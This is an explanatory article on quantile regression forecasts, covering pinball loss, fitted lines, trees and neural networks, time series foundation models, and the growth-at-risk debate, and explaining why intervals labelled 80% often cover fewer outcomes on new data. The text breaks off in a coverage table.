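# What quantile regression forecasts do and do not say about uncertainty

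## Quantile forecasts and how quantile regression produces them

Quantile regression is a statistical method that forecasts an uncertain quantity as several cut-off values, each with a probability attached, instead of one best guess. A forecast of tomorrow's demand might give the levels that demand should stay below one time in ten, half the time, and nine times in ten. Grid operators use the method to forecast power flows, and economists use it to forecast macroeconomic series. It took its modern form in 1978 as a way of fitting straight lines to data, and most of the large neural networks that now forecast time series rely on the same idea.

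Ordinary least squares regression estimates the average outcome for given inputs. *Quantile Regression* (Koenker and Hallock, 2001) presents quantile regression as an extension of this method, from one model of the average to a set of models for several quantiles. The average alone doesn't show how uncertain the outcome is. Two days can have the same average demand of 100 units even though demand is almost certain on one and could be nearly anything on the other.

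### Quantiles, intervals and coverage

Suppose tomorrow's demand for a product follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20. No real forecaster knows this much, but assuming it here lets us calculate the right answers exactly and compare a forecast with them.

The quantile at level τ, where τ is between 0 and 1, is the value that the outcome falls at or below with probability τ. The 0.5 quantile is the median, which is 100 for this bell curve. The 0.9 quantile of any normal distribution lies 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, which is 125.6 here. By symmetry, the 0.1 quantile is 74.4.

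The number 125.6 therefore means that demand will be at or below 125.6 with probability 0.9, and above it on one such day in ten. It is not a prediction of demand itself or an upper limit on it. Similarly, demand will be at or below 74.4 on one such day in ten. Demand is equally likely to fall above or below the median, which is why many forecasters report the median when asked for a single figure.

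In symbols, let $Y$ be the uncertain outcome and let $F(y) = P(Y \le y)$ be its distribution function, the probability that the outcome is at most $y$. The quantile at level τ is

$$q_\tau = \inf\{y : F(y) \ge \tau\},$$

the smallest value at which the distribution function reaches τ. For a smooth curve like the one in the example this comes down to $F(q_\tau) = \tau$. The word "smallest" settles the cases in which several values would do.

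Forecasters usually know some inputs $x$ for the day ahead, such as the weekday or the expected temperature. The conditional quantile $q_\tau(x)$ is the $\tau$ quantile of the outcome among cases with inputs $x$, defined as above but with $F(y \mid x)$ in place of $F(y)$. If demand on a hot Saturday has a mean of 140 and a standard deviation of 30, its 0.9 quantile is 178.4, while the 0.9 quantile for an ordinary Tuesday may still be 125.6, as in the example above. Quantile regression estimates $q_\tau(x)$ as a function of the inputs.

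Two quantiles make a prediction interval. The interval between the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles runs from 74.4 to 125.6. One tenth of the probability lies below it and one tenth above, so it holds the remaining 80%. That 80% is the interval's stated coverage, the share of outcomes that should fall inside it. A single quantile also has a stated coverage, which for the 0.9 quantile means that 90% of outcomes should fall at or below it.

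Observed coverage is a count. Someone collects forecasts and outcomes for days that played no part in fitting the model, and works out what share of the outcomes landed where the label put them. If 150 of 200 outcomes fell inside intervals labelled 80%, the observed coverage is 75%. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) gives the count for a single quantile as

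$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{y_n \le \hat q_\tau(x_n)\},$$

where the hat marks a forecast as opposed to the true quantile, and the symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals one when the condition in braces holds and zero otherwise. A forecast is calibrated when this share agrees with τ. In the demand example the two agree, apart from the luck of the draw, because the quantiles are the true ones. A fitted model has only estimates, and its intervals may hold fewer outcomes than their label states.

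### The pinball loss

Fitting a quantile raises a difficulty that fitting an average does not. Each day brings one demand figure, and no day ever brings a quantile. If the forecast of the 0.9 quantile was 125.6 and demand turned out to be 108, nothing in that single day shows whether 125.6 was right. The remedy is an error measure whose average over many days is lowest when the forecast is the quantile wanted. The usual choice is the pinball loss, also called the quantile loss. For a forecast $q$ and an outcome $y$ it is

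$$\rho_\tau(y - q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q. \end{cases}$$

The loss is τ for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 1−τ for each unit by which it falls short. With τ at 0.9 and a forecast of 125.6, a demand of 135.6 gives a loss of 9 and a demand of 115.6 gives a loss of 1, although both miss by ten units. The heavier penalty for forecasting too low pushes the forecast upward.

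Imagine raising the forecast by one unit. On days when demand lands above it, the gap closes by a unit and the charge falls by τ. On days when demand lands below it, the gap opens by a unit and the charge rises by 1−τ. (A few outcomes may fall within the one-unit step itself; they cease to matter as the step shrinks.) Days of the costlier-to-raise sort, with demand below the forecast, have probability $F(q)$, and the others have probability $1 - F(q)$. The expected change per unit is therefore

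$$(1-\tau)\,F(q) - \tau\,(1 - F(q)) = F(q) - \tau.$$

As long as the probability of landing below the forecast is smaller than τ, this is negative and raising the forecast reduces the expected loss. Once the probability exceeds τ, raising the forecast further adds more expected loss than it removes. The two effects balance where $F(q) = \tau$, which is the definition of the quantile. The table shows this balance for the 0.9 quantile of the demand example.

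| Forecast | Probability that demand is at or below it | Change in expected loss per unit raised | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | −0.40 | 7.98 |
| 110 | 0.69 | −0.21 | 4.96 |
| 120 | 0.84 | −0.06 | 3.67 |
| 125.6 | 0.90 | 0 | 3.51 |
| 130 | 0.93 | +0.03 | 3.59 |
| 140 | 0.98 | +0.08 | 4.17 |

The loss is lowest at 125.6, as expected, but the curve is shallow near its minimum. A forecast of 130 raises the average daily loss by only about 0.08.

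Koenker's textbook *Quantile Regression* (2005) derives the same condition by setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero. It also explains the condition in terms of the losses from guessing too low or too high. If the loss from guessing a unit too low is three times the loss from guessing a unit too high, the best guess is the 75th percentile, because the outcome should then be three times as likely to fall below the guess as above it. A shop faces this kind of choice when it decides how much stock to order.

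At τ = 0.5, the pinball loss gives over-prediction and under-prediction the same weight of one half, so it equals half the absolute error, $|y - q|/2$. Halving the loss does not change which forecast minimises it. A model that minimises the average absolute error therefore estimates the median, even if its developers don't think of it as quantile regression.

Minimizing expected squared error gives the mean of $Y$ rather than a quantile. Raising the forecast $q$ slightly changes $(y - q)^2$ by $2(q - y)$ per unit, and the expected change is zero when $q$ equals the mean. The size of this change grows with the distance between the forecast and the outcome, whereas the change in pinball loss depends only on whether the outcome is above or below the forecast. Slightly raising a forecast of 125.6 therefore reduces the pinball loss equally on a day with a demand of 130 and a day with a demand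 of 300, but it reduces the squared error about forty times more on the second day.

In the bell-curve example the mean and the median are both 100, so the best forecast is the same under absolute and squared error. When a distribution is lopsided, the two best forecasts can be far apart. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated a volatile asset whose median value on any day was 0.455 times its mean. One forecaster knew the process and always gave the true mean, while a pessimist gave 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist did very slightly better on absolute error, at 0.96 against 0.97, and much worse on squared error. A forecaster who gave the true median had an absolute error of 0.86. Gneiting recommends naming the target, either the mean or a particular quantile, before scoring forecasts, and then using an error measure that is lowest at that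 target.

### Fitting lines

In practice the forecaster doesn't know the distribution but has a record of past days, and can estimate a quantile by sorting it. For example, the 0.9 quantile of 1,000 past demands is roughly the 900th from the bottom. Minimising the total pinball loss over the record gives the same answer. Koenker calls this having "replaced sorting by optimizing", and it is useful when the forecast depends on inputs such as temperature, weekday and recent sales. Hardly any two days share the same inputs, so there are usually too few matching days to sort. The total loss can still be calculated over all the days, using a separate forecast for each.

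Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, built the method on this observation. They let the quantile be a linear function of the inputs and chose the coefficients that minimise the total loss:

$$\hat\beta(\tau) = \arg\min_{b} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_\tau\big(y_i - x_i^\top b\big).$$

Here $x_i$ lists the inputs on day $i$, including a constant, and $b$ lists the coefficients that multiply them. The forecaster repeats the fit for each quantile level and gets a separate set of coefficients for each. If temperature is the only other input, the fits give one line for the 0.1 quantile and another for the 0.9 quantile, and their slopes can differ. If the upper line rises three units per degree and the lower line rises one, the interval between them widens by two units with each degree of warming. Least squares with the usual assumption of equal scatter at all temperatures would miss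 this widening.

The median case is much older than 1978. In the eighteenth century Roger Boscovich wanted to know how far the earth bulges at the equator. He had five measurements of the length of a degree of latitude, taken at places from Quito to Lapland, and he proposed fitting a line by minimising the sum of absolute errors, on the condition that the errors add up to zero. Edgeworth dropped the condition in 1888, but the computation remained difficult. According to Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, the approach languished until the 1950s, when researchers recognised the problem as a linear program, a type of optimisation that computers solve routinely. As far as Koenker knows, nobody before the mid-1970s had thought it worth fitting regression lines for quantiles other than the median.

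Counting the observations below their fitted lines persuaded Bassett and Koenker that the lines deserved to be called quantiles. If $N$ of the $n$ observations lie strictly below the fitted line and the model has $p$ coefficients, then τ must lie between $N/n$ and $(N+p)/n$, barring coincidences in the data. With 1,000 days, five coefficients and τ at 0.9, between 895 and 900 days fall below the line. The count concerns the days used for fitting, and it holds even if the true quantile is not a straight line.

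Boscovich's five measurements also show how such a fit behaves with very little data. Ten lines join pairs of the five points, but as τ increases from 0 to 1, quantile regression selects only four of them, starting with the line through Quito and Rome and ending with the line through Lapland and the Cape of Good Hope.

### Fitting trees and neural networks

The pinball loss can be used to fit models other than straight lines. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, describe quantile regression for any family of functions $f_\theta$, where θ stands for everything that training can adjust. Training chooses the θ with the lowest average value of $\rho_\tau(y_i - f_\theta(x_i))$ over the training data. The family can be linear functions, neural networks or ensembles of decision trees.

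A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, with a number at the end of each path. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, each fitted to correct the sum of the trees before it. Under the pinball loss, the next tree's target for each training case is τ if the outcome was above the current forecast and −(1−τ) if it was below.

Statnett, which operates Norway's power grid, used boosted trees to forecast flows of balancing power on the undersea cables to Denmark. It trained one model at τ = 0.1 and another at τ = 0.9, and took the range between their outputs as an 80% interval. A third model, at τ = 0.5, can supply a median forecast. One end of the interval was often zero because, according to Statnett, the inputs often predict the direction of the flow more reliably than its size. Adding the same margin on both sides of a best guess could not produce an interval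 of that shape.

Probabl's tutorial *Computing prediction intervals using quantile regression* follows the same pattern to forecast electricity load 24 hours ahead, using levels 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. The forecasts at 0.05 and 0.95 form an interval with a stated coverage of 90%.

A neural network can forecast all the quantile levels at once. Its inner layers turn the inputs into a summary, and a separate output for each level converts that summary into a forecast. Training minimises the pinball loss averaged over the levels and the data. *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026) describes a model of this design with nine levels, whose outputs are linear functions of the last layer.

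Both tree models and neural networks can forecast a 0.8 quantile that is higher than their forecast of the 0.9 quantile for the same day, unless their design prevents it. Statisticians call this crossing, and it is impossible for true quantiles. Some users sort the forecasts into ascending order before using them, and others leave them as they are.

### The output of time series foundation models

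A time series foundation model is a large neural network trained once on many series, such as sales, web traffic or weather records, and then applied to new series without refitting. Google's TimesFM-3, released in August 2026, has 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion data points. It outputs nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, for each series at every future step (Jain and Sen, 2026, *TimesFM-3*).

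If such a model forecast the true quantiles of tomorrow's demand in the example, its nine numbers would be 74.4, 83.2, 89.5, 94.9, 100, 105.1, 110.5, 116.8 and 125.6. A user can form intervals by pairing the values from the outside in. The first and last make the 80% interval, and the second and eighth, 83.2 and 116.8, make a 60% interval.

This kind of output has become the usual one. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* sorts sixteen models by what they produce, and eight of them directly output quantiles at fixed levels, with the pinball loss or a weighted version of it as the standard training objective. The other eight follow three older or rarer designs:

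- Lag-Llama and three others output the parameters of a probability curve, such as its centre and width, and the user derives quantiles from the curve.
- Chronos-T5 and TabPFN-TS divide the range of possible values into bins and give each bin a probability. Adding up the bins from the bottom until the total reaches τ yields the quantile.
- Sundial and TimeDiT generate many possible futures at random, and the quantiles come from sorting those futures.

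Some forecasting models have switched to fixed quantiles in later versions. Chronos-T5 used bins, while the later Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2 output quantiles. Moirai's first version predicted a mixture of probability curves, which version 2.0 replaced with nine quantile levels from 0.1 to 0.9, according to *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026). *MACROCAST* (2026), a model for macroeconomic series, uses the same nine levels and takes the median as its single best forecast.

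A fixed list of quantiles limits what a user can ask for. *Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) compared TimesFM-3 with classical methods but could test no interval wider than 80%, because the model's nine quantiles run only from the 10th percentile to the 90th. Someone who needs the level that demand will exceed on one day in a hundred needs the 99th percentile, which the model does not provide.

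*Aurora-X* (2026) instead gives its network the level τ as an input, alongside the network's summary of the series, and the network returns the forecast for that level. During training, the program draws levels at random between 0 and 1 and applies the pinball loss at each one, so a user can later request any quantile, such as the median or the 0.99 quantile.

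## What the spread between quantiles describes and what it leaves out

A user who receives several quantiles instead of a single forecast learns roughly how far off the forecast is likely to be. In the demand example, the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles are 74.4 and 125.6, so demand should fall within about 26 units of the median on four days in five.

Those two quantiles are equally far from the median because the example uses a symmetrical curve, but many real quantities are lopsided. Suppose a repair job takes 100 minutes at the median, and the logarithm of its duration follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4. The 0.1 quantile is then 60 minutes, which is 40 below the median, and the 0.9 quantile is 167 minutes, which is 67 above it. A range of "100 minutes, give or take 50" also covers about 80% of jobs, but 16% take longer than 150 minutes and only 4% take less than 50,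 which matters if the next train leaves after 150 minutes.

The spread can also change with the inputs. If each kilometre adds 1.5 minutes to a courier's median delivery time and 0.25 minutes to the standard deviation, the 80% interval runs from 11.8 to 18.2 minutes for a 10-kilometre trip and from 47 to 73 minutes for a 40-kilometre trip. A fixed margin of eight minutes either side of the median would cover nearly all the short trips but only 58% of the long ones.

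### Where forecast errors come from

All these numbers are for a forecaster who knows the true distribution. Even then, demand varies from day to day, and more past data would not remove that variation. Better inputs can reduce it. If demand depends partly on temperature, for example, its spread is smaller among days with the same temperature than among all days.

A forecast can also be wrong in ways that the spread between quantiles leaves out. If there is little data, the fitted quantiles may miss the true ones by chance. The model may also have the wrong shape, such as a straight line where the true quantile curves. More data then brings the fit closer to the best straight line, but not to the true curve. Finally, the process may change after the data is collected, for example when a competitor opens across the street.

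*When Is Growth at Risk?* (Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues, 2020), a study of economic forecasts, calls the first three of these stochastic, estimation and model uncertainty. It notes that a test on new data reflects all three at once. Estimation uncertainty can also be measured on the data used for fitting, but only by assuming the model is correct.

The forecast that minimises the expected pinball loss is the true quantile for the given inputs, which depends only on how outcomes vary among cases with those inputs. The loss contains no term for the length of the record, the other models the forecaster might have chosen, or what will happen if customers change their habits. If the record has only 100 days, training does not widen the interval to allow for the shortage of data.

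Errors from the other sources raise the loss on new data because they move the forecast away from the true quantile. But the loss is a single total, so a high loss could come from a badly fitted quantile or from demand that is hard to predict.

Models trained on many series at once are a partial exception. Such a model takes the recent history of a series as input, and if that history is short, similar histories in the training data will have continued in many different ways. The quantile forecasts that minimize the loss are then far apart, because uncertainty about which kind of series this is appears as variation in outcomes for the same inputs. The spread still leaves out the model's own fitting error and any difference between the training series and the new one.

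### Prediction intervals and confidence intervals

A prediction interval describes where the next outcome is likely to fall, while a confidence interval around an estimated quantile describes how precisely the data determine that quantile. People often confuse the two because both are ranges with a percentage attached.

Take the 0.9 quantile of demand, 125.6, and suppose the forecaster has to estimate it from 100 independent days with the same inputs. On average 90 of those days fall at or below the true quantile, but the share varies from one sample of 100 days to another, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/100} = 0.03$. Near the true quantile, one unit of demand holds about 0.0088 of the probability. An error of 0.03 in the share therefore corresponds to an error of about 3.4 units in the quantile. In general, for $n$ independent days,

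$$\text{standard error of } \hat q_\tau \approx \frac{1}{f(q_\tau)}\sqrt{\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{n}},$$

where $f$ is the probability density, the height of the bell curve at that point. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way. Over many repeated samples, intervals calculated like this contain the true quantile about 95% of the time. The table gives the interval for an estimate that happens to land exactly on the true value.

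| Past days | 95% confidence interval for the 0.9 quantile | Probability that demand is at or below each end |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 118.9 to 132.3 | 83% to 95% |
| 400 | 122.3 to 129.0 | 87% to 93% |
| 10,000 | 125.0 to 126.3 | 89% to 91% |

The confidence interval shrinks towards a point as the record grows, but the 80% prediction interval stays about 51 units wide because demand is as variable as before. With 100 days of data, a forecaster could easily report a 0.9 quantile that demand stays below only 83% of the time, without any mistake in the fitting. This estimation error also tends to make intervals contain too few outcomes on average, as the next section explains.

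Estimates are less precise towards the tails, where there are few observations. With 100 days, the standard error is about 2.5 units at the median, 3.4 at the 0.9 quantile and 7.5 at the 0.99 quantile. The last figure is rough, since only about one day in the record lies beyond that level. Dependence between days makes the estimates even less precise, because 100 days from a few long hot and cold spells carry less information than 100 unrelated days.

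The bootstrap is a common way to get a confidence interval for models more complicated than a sorted list. The forecaster draws a new set of days at random from the record, with repeats allowed, refits the model, and does this perhaps a thousand times. The range of the refitted 0.9 quantiles shows how much the estimate depends on which days are in the record. For time series, the forecaster draws blocks of neighbouring days to preserve the dependence between them. The resulting interval does not account for a wrong choice of model or a later change in the process.

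A list of nine quantiles alone does not show how precisely they were estimated, because the same 74.4 and 125.6 could come from a fit to 100 days or to 10,000.

### Quantiles that cross

Estimation error is sometimes visible because the fitted quantiles cross. If the fitted 0.8 quantile is 121 and the fitted 0.9 quantile is 118, at least one of them must be wrong. Quantiles can cross because the usual fit chooses each level by its own pinball loss and doesn't constrain the levels to stay in order. Crossing happens most easily between neighbouring levels, whose true values are close together, and for inputs with few similar cases in the record.

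Quantile lines can also cross because the model requires them to be straight. Suppose the 0.1 and 0.9 lines from the earlier temperature example, which rise by one and three units per degree, are at 90 and 130 units when the temperature is 20 degrees. They meet at 0 degrees, and on colder days the 0.1 line is above the 0.9 line. Two straight lines with different slopes always meet somewhere, so the forecaster can only hope that they meet far from the temperatures that matter.

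Sorting the forecasts never increases their total absolute error and sometimes reduces it substantially. In the demand example, the true 0.8 and 0.9 quantiles are 116.8 and 125.6. If the fitted values are 121 and 118, their absolute errors add up to 11.8 units. Sorting them to 118 and 121 reduces the total to 5.8.

Now suppose the fitted values are 112 and 110, both too low. Sorting turns them into 110 and 112, but the errors still add up to 20.4 units, and demand is at or below the supposed 0.9 quantile of 112 only 73% of the time. Sorting has also removed the crossing, which was the only visible sign of a problem, so it helps to record beforehand how often the quantiles crossed and for which inputs. The absence of crossing proves little, since a model with fitted values of 105 and 112 would have the same poor 0.9 quantile.

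### Growth-at-risk

Economists have argued for years over these sources of error in growth-at-risk, a forecast of how badly an economy might do. Growth-at-risk is usually the 0.05 quantile of growth in gross domestic product (GDP), given present conditions. If it is −2%, growth should be at or below −2% one time in twenty. Policy institutions in many countries monitor it, and the International Monetary Fund uses it in its reviews of member countries. According to *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of New York developed the framework to update its forecast distributions for each meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates.

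The standard version is a linear quantile regression with two inputs:

$$Q_\tau(y_{t+4}) = \alpha_\tau + \beta_\tau\, g_t + \gamma_\tau\, f_t.$$

Here $y_{t+4}$ is average growth over the next four quarters, $g_t$ is growth in the current quarter, and $f_t$ is an index of financial conditions. For the United States, the index is usually the Chicago Fed's National Financial Conditions Index, which averages more than a hundred indicators of risk, credit and leverage. Positive values mean borrowing conditions are tighter than average.

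Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2019) found in *Vulnerable Growth* that the lower quantiles of US growth move with financial conditions while the upper quantiles stay fairly stable. The slope $\gamma_\tau$ is strongly negative at low quantiles and close to zero at high ones. They also reported, in a 2018 post on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, that the slope is steepest for the worst 5% of outcomes.

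They explained the pattern by two changes that occur together when financial conditions tighten. Expected growth falls, and growth becomes more variable. Suppose growth follows a bell curve, and expected growth drops from 3% to 1.5% while the standard deviation rises from 1.5 to 2.4 points. The 0.05 quantile then falls from 0.5% to −2.4%, because both changes push it down. The 0.95 quantile stays at about 5.5%, because the wider spread offsets the lower average. A forecast of the average alone would show a slowdown of 1.5 points, only about half the fall in the 0.05 quantile.

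The 2019 article also tested whether the slopes differ from the ordinary least squares slope, which describes the effect on average growth. The difference was significant at both low and high quantiles, as quoted in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), but at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. Adding current growth to the regression did not significantly change the slopes on the financial index.

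### Testing the warning on data not used for fitting

A central bank wants to know whether it could have used the lower quantile as a timely warning. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues suspected that much of the information in the financial index was already available from other economic data, since credit spreads and output tend to move at the same time in a recession. They therefore condensed a large monthly database into two summary series. The first, a global factor, captured what all the real and financial variables had in common, and the second, a financial factor, captured what the financial variables shared beyond that.

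They compared three quantile regression models. One used only current GDP growth, another added the global factor, and the third used growth and both factors. They first fitted the models to data from 1975 to early 1984 and forecast growth one and four quarters ahead. They then added one more quarter's data, refitted the models and forecast again, repeating this until 2019. For each forecast, they fitted a smooth curve through the estimated quantiles, allowing for lopsidedness and heavy tails.

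None of the three models gave noticeable advance warning of recessions. At the start of 2008, all of them gave a low probability to the downturn that was beginning. The forecast spread widened around that recession, but a few quarters late, after credit spreads had jumped at the end of 2008. The researchers also scored each forecast by the likelihood it had given to the growth that followed. Adding the financial factor made almost no difference to the score one quarter ahead and brought a very small and inconsistent gain four quarters ahead.

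Their other test measured estimation uncertainty. They fitted a single model to US data from 1975 to 2019, in which the centre, spread and lopsidedness of the growth distribution could change with the two factors and with past growth. The Bayesian method gave a 90% credible band for each feature in each quarter, a range that contains the feature with 90% probability if the model is right. The average was fairly well determined. The bands for the standard deviation were wide, especially in the quarters when the standard deviation seemed to change most, and those for lopsidedness and tail weight were wider still. The estimated probability of a recession rose and fell over time almost entirely because the average did.

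This finding shows that 45 years of quarterly data is too little to tell how much the lower tail moves separately from the average. That bears directly on the New York Fed economists' explanation, in which half of the fall in the bad case may come from a wider spread. The finding does not show that the spread is constant, because a wide band is compatible with a large change as well as with none. The bands would be wider if they also allowed for the model being wrong.

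The researchers also looked for useful predictors in thirteen advanced economies, which had a total of 99 country-years of banking crisis from 1980 to 2016. They found little agreement across countries on which variables forecast the average or the spread, or even on the direction of the effect.

Mark Gertler, in a comment printed with the article by Plagborg-Møller and colleagues, accepted the result but interpreted it more narrowly. The financial factor leaves out everything that financial markets and the real economy have in common at the same moment. It is therefore a fair test of whether financial markets give an early warning independent of other data, but not of whether financial trouble makes recessions worse, because most theories of how it does so rest on the simultaneous feedback that the factor excludes.

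### The replies

In *Growth-at-Risk is Investment-at-Risk* (2025), Amburgey and McCracken of the St. Louis Fed forecast the low quantiles of US growth from 1988 to 2019 with two models, one that used only past growth and one that also used the financial index. They used the figures available to forecasters at the time. Official past versions of the index start only in 2011, so for earlier years they used versions they had reconstructed in *On the real-time predictive content of financial condition indices for growth* (2023). The table shows how much adding the index changed the average pinball loss.

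| Quantile of GDP growth | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −46% | −46% |
| 0.1 | −36% | −44% |
| 0.5 | +10% | +9% |
| 0.9 | +3% | +8% |
| 0.95 | +3% | +5% |

All four reductions in loss at the low quantiles are statistically significant, but the only significant increase is at the median one quarter ahead. The index makes the median forecast worse and nearly halves the loss at the 0.05 quantile, as the 2019 article would lead one to expect. A comparison of median forecasts alone would have missed the benefit.

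The simpler model had no data on employment, production or orders, so part of the index's gain may come from acting as a proxy for them, which was the original objection. The comparison also rests on very few bad quarters. Over about 127 quarters, growth should fall below a correct 0.05 quantile only about six times, so a few quarters around 2008 can determine the result.

*Reading the Room with AI* (Ortiz and Rodrigo, 2026) is mainly about disagreement in the minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, but it also reports what the financial index adds to a much larger quantile regression, which already uses 123 economic and financial series. With so many inputs and so few quarters, an ordinary regression would fit noise in the data, so Ortiz and Rodrigo added a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. In 70 forecasts of growth over the following four quarters, with outcomes from late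 2008 to early 2026, the index cut the loss by 16% across the quantiles from 0.05 to 0.25. It raised the loss by about 4% in the middle of the distribution and 3% in the upper part.

This partly answers the objection, since 62 of the 123 series measure real activity. But each outcome covers four quarters, so neighbouring outcomes overlap, and Ortiz and Rodrigo put the effective sample at about twenty independent observations. Another of their measures, the spread of the committee members' own growth projections, raised the loss in the same low quantiles by 16%, and they could not distinguish that change from zero. A 16% change is therefore not enough by itself to rule out chance in a sample of this size.

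Lin and Song (2026), in *Uniform Inference for Parameters Identified by Conditional Quantile Restrictions*, fitted and tested the standard regression on the same US data, from 1971 to 2025. They first tested the hypothesis that the slope on financial conditions is zero at every quantile from 0.1 to 0.9. They rejected it at the 5% level for growth one quarter ahead, but only at the 10% level for growth over four quarters. When they ended the data before 2020, they could not reject it for four-quarter growth even at the 10% level.

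They then asked whether one negative slope could fit all those quantiles. If it could, tighter conditions would move the whole distribution down without widening it, and an ordinary forecast of the average would give the same warning. They could not rule out a single slope at either horizon. For the quantiles from 0.05 to 0.30 alone, they did reject the least squares slope for four-quarter growth, and did so in every variation they reported, including the sample that stopped before 2020. The lower tail seems to respond differently from the average, although the evidence over the whole range is weaker than a chart of the fitted slopes suggests.

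A different kind of model also produces growth with a lower tail that moves more than its upper tail. In *Risk in a Data-Rich Model*, Caldara, Mumtaz and Zhong (2026) modeled 116 monthly US series using a few common influences that drive the economy, each of which can become more variable as its level changes. Their model did about as well as quantile regression for real activity and better in the tails of inflation and financial variables. Because two such different models agree, the pattern is less likely to come from the choice of model, although both were fitted to data from much the same few recessions.

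Change in the process is harder to deal with. Growth-at-risk regressions usually keep one set of coefficients for the whole sample, and *Time-Varying Quantile VAR Models* (2026) warns that this can hide changes in how strongly bad outcomes respond to credit conditions. The paper proposes a method that lets the coefficients drift gradually and applies it to industrial production and corporate bond spreads since 1919. The pandemic brought a far more abrupt change. Annualised US growth was about −35% in the second quarter of 2020 and about 30% in the third, and quantile regressions fitted to those quarters gave very different coefficients. Amburgey and McCracken therefore left the period out of their main tests, which policymakers working in 2020 could not do. When they did forecast through it, they kept the coefficients at their 2019 values.

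The two sides' results conflict less than their conclusions do. The replies support the claim that US financial conditions contain information about the lower tail of growth that growth itself does not, and perhaps some that a broad set of other data does not. Plagborg-Møller et al.'s evidence concerns timing and precision, and later work has not overturned it. No study here shows that the lower quantile would have fallen well before the 2008 recession began, or that the data can establish how far the tail moves independently of the average. A committee can reasonably treat a sharp fall in growth-at-risk as a sign of increased danger, but it has much less reason to treat −2% as different from −3%.

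A lower pinball loss or a significant slope also does not establish that growth falls below the forecast 0.05 quantile in 5% of quarters. That requires counting how often it does in new data. *Robust Econometrics for Growth-at-Risk* (2025) did this with long historical records and found that growth fell below its own method's quantiles about as often as their levels implied, a closer match than the existing method achieved. Forecasters can also adjust growth-at-risk quantiles after fitting, by conformal prediction, but this also requires past forecasts and outcomes to determine the size of the adjustment.

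## Why an interval labelled 80% may not contain 80% of outcomes

Tomorrow's demand follows the same bell curve as before, with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20. One forecaster gives 74.4, 100 and 125.6 for the 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles, and another gives 87.2, 100 and 112.8. Both label the range between their lowest and highest numbers an 80% interval.

Suppose a forecaster takes the standard deviation of daily demand to be 10 units when it is actually 20. The resulting interval, labelled 80%, is too narrow and contains demand on only 48% of days. The wider interval, based on the correct standard deviation, contains it on 80%. A shop that relies on the narrow forecast and stocks 112.8 units expects to run out on one day in ten, but will run out on about one day in four.

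The six numbers don't show which forecaster is right. The one with the narrow interval may even seem better informed, since good inputs do make intervals narrower. One day's demand doesn't show who is right either, because a correct 80% interval also misses one day in five. The difference only becomes clear over many days. In 100 days, the wide interval should contain about 80 outcomes and the narrow one about 48.

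### From training data to new data

Many users skip this count and rely on the training method instead. The model learned to forecast the 0.9 quantile, they reason, so 90% of outcomes will fall at or below its forecasts. The argument has four steps:

1. The expected pinball loss at τ = 0.9 is lowest at the true 0.9 quantile.
2. Training finds the model with the lowest average pinball loss on the training data.
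3. About 90% of the training outcomes therefore lie at or below the fitted values.
4. New outcomes will fall at or below the fitted values as often as the training outcomes did.

The statement about expected loss is true for any distribution. The argument also depends on training minimizing the loss on the training data. A computer can find the exact minimum in linear quantile regression, but training a neural network finds only an approximate one, and developers often stop training early on purpose.

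Bassett and Koenker showed that the share of training outcomes below the fitted quantile matches the stated level, as long as the model has an intercept, a constant that moves all its forecasts up or down together. For neural networks trained on the pinball loss, *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (2026) states that coverage on other data should match the stated level if the learned quantiles are correct.

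The argument fails when it moves from training outcomes to new ones, because the model was fitted to the training outcomes, including their random variation, and not to the new ones. Suppose a shop has demand data for eleven past days, all with the same conditions. The pinball loss at 0.9 is lowest at the tenth-lowest demand, and ten of the eleven days, or 91%, lie at or below that value. Demand on a twelfth day is equally likely to take any of the twelve places in the combined ranking. It falls below the shop's estimate if it takes one of the lowest ten, which has a probability of 10/12, or 83%. With 101 past days, 90.1% of them lie at or below the estimate, and the probability that a new day falls below it is 89.2%.

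A model with many inputs can fit its training data more closely than a model with few, because each additional coefficient lets it fit more of the chance variation in that data. This is called overfitting. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, show its effect on simulated data for which a linear model was exactly right. They fitted the 0.9 quantile to 300 cases at a time. With one input, about 10% of new outcomes exceeded the fitted quantile, as they should. With 15 or 30 inputs the share was visibly too high, and with 90 inputs it was more than 20%.

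### How much coverage a linear fit loses

Bai and colleagues worked out the size of this shortfall. For a linear model with $d$ inputs, fitted to $n$ cases at a level τ above 0.5, they proved that

$$\text{coverage on new data} \approx \tau - \left(\tau - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\frac{d}{n}.$$

With ten training cases per input, $d/n$ is 0.1, and the fitted 0.9 quantile covers about 86% of new outcomes. About 14% of outcomes therefore fall above it, instead of 10%, and about 14% fall below the fitted 0.1 quantile. The interval between the two covers about 72% of outcomes. The table gives the formula's results for other cases.

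| Inputs per training case ($d/n$) | 0.8 quantile | 0.9 quantile | 0.95 quantile | Interval from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 79.4% | 89.2% | 94.1% | 78.4% |
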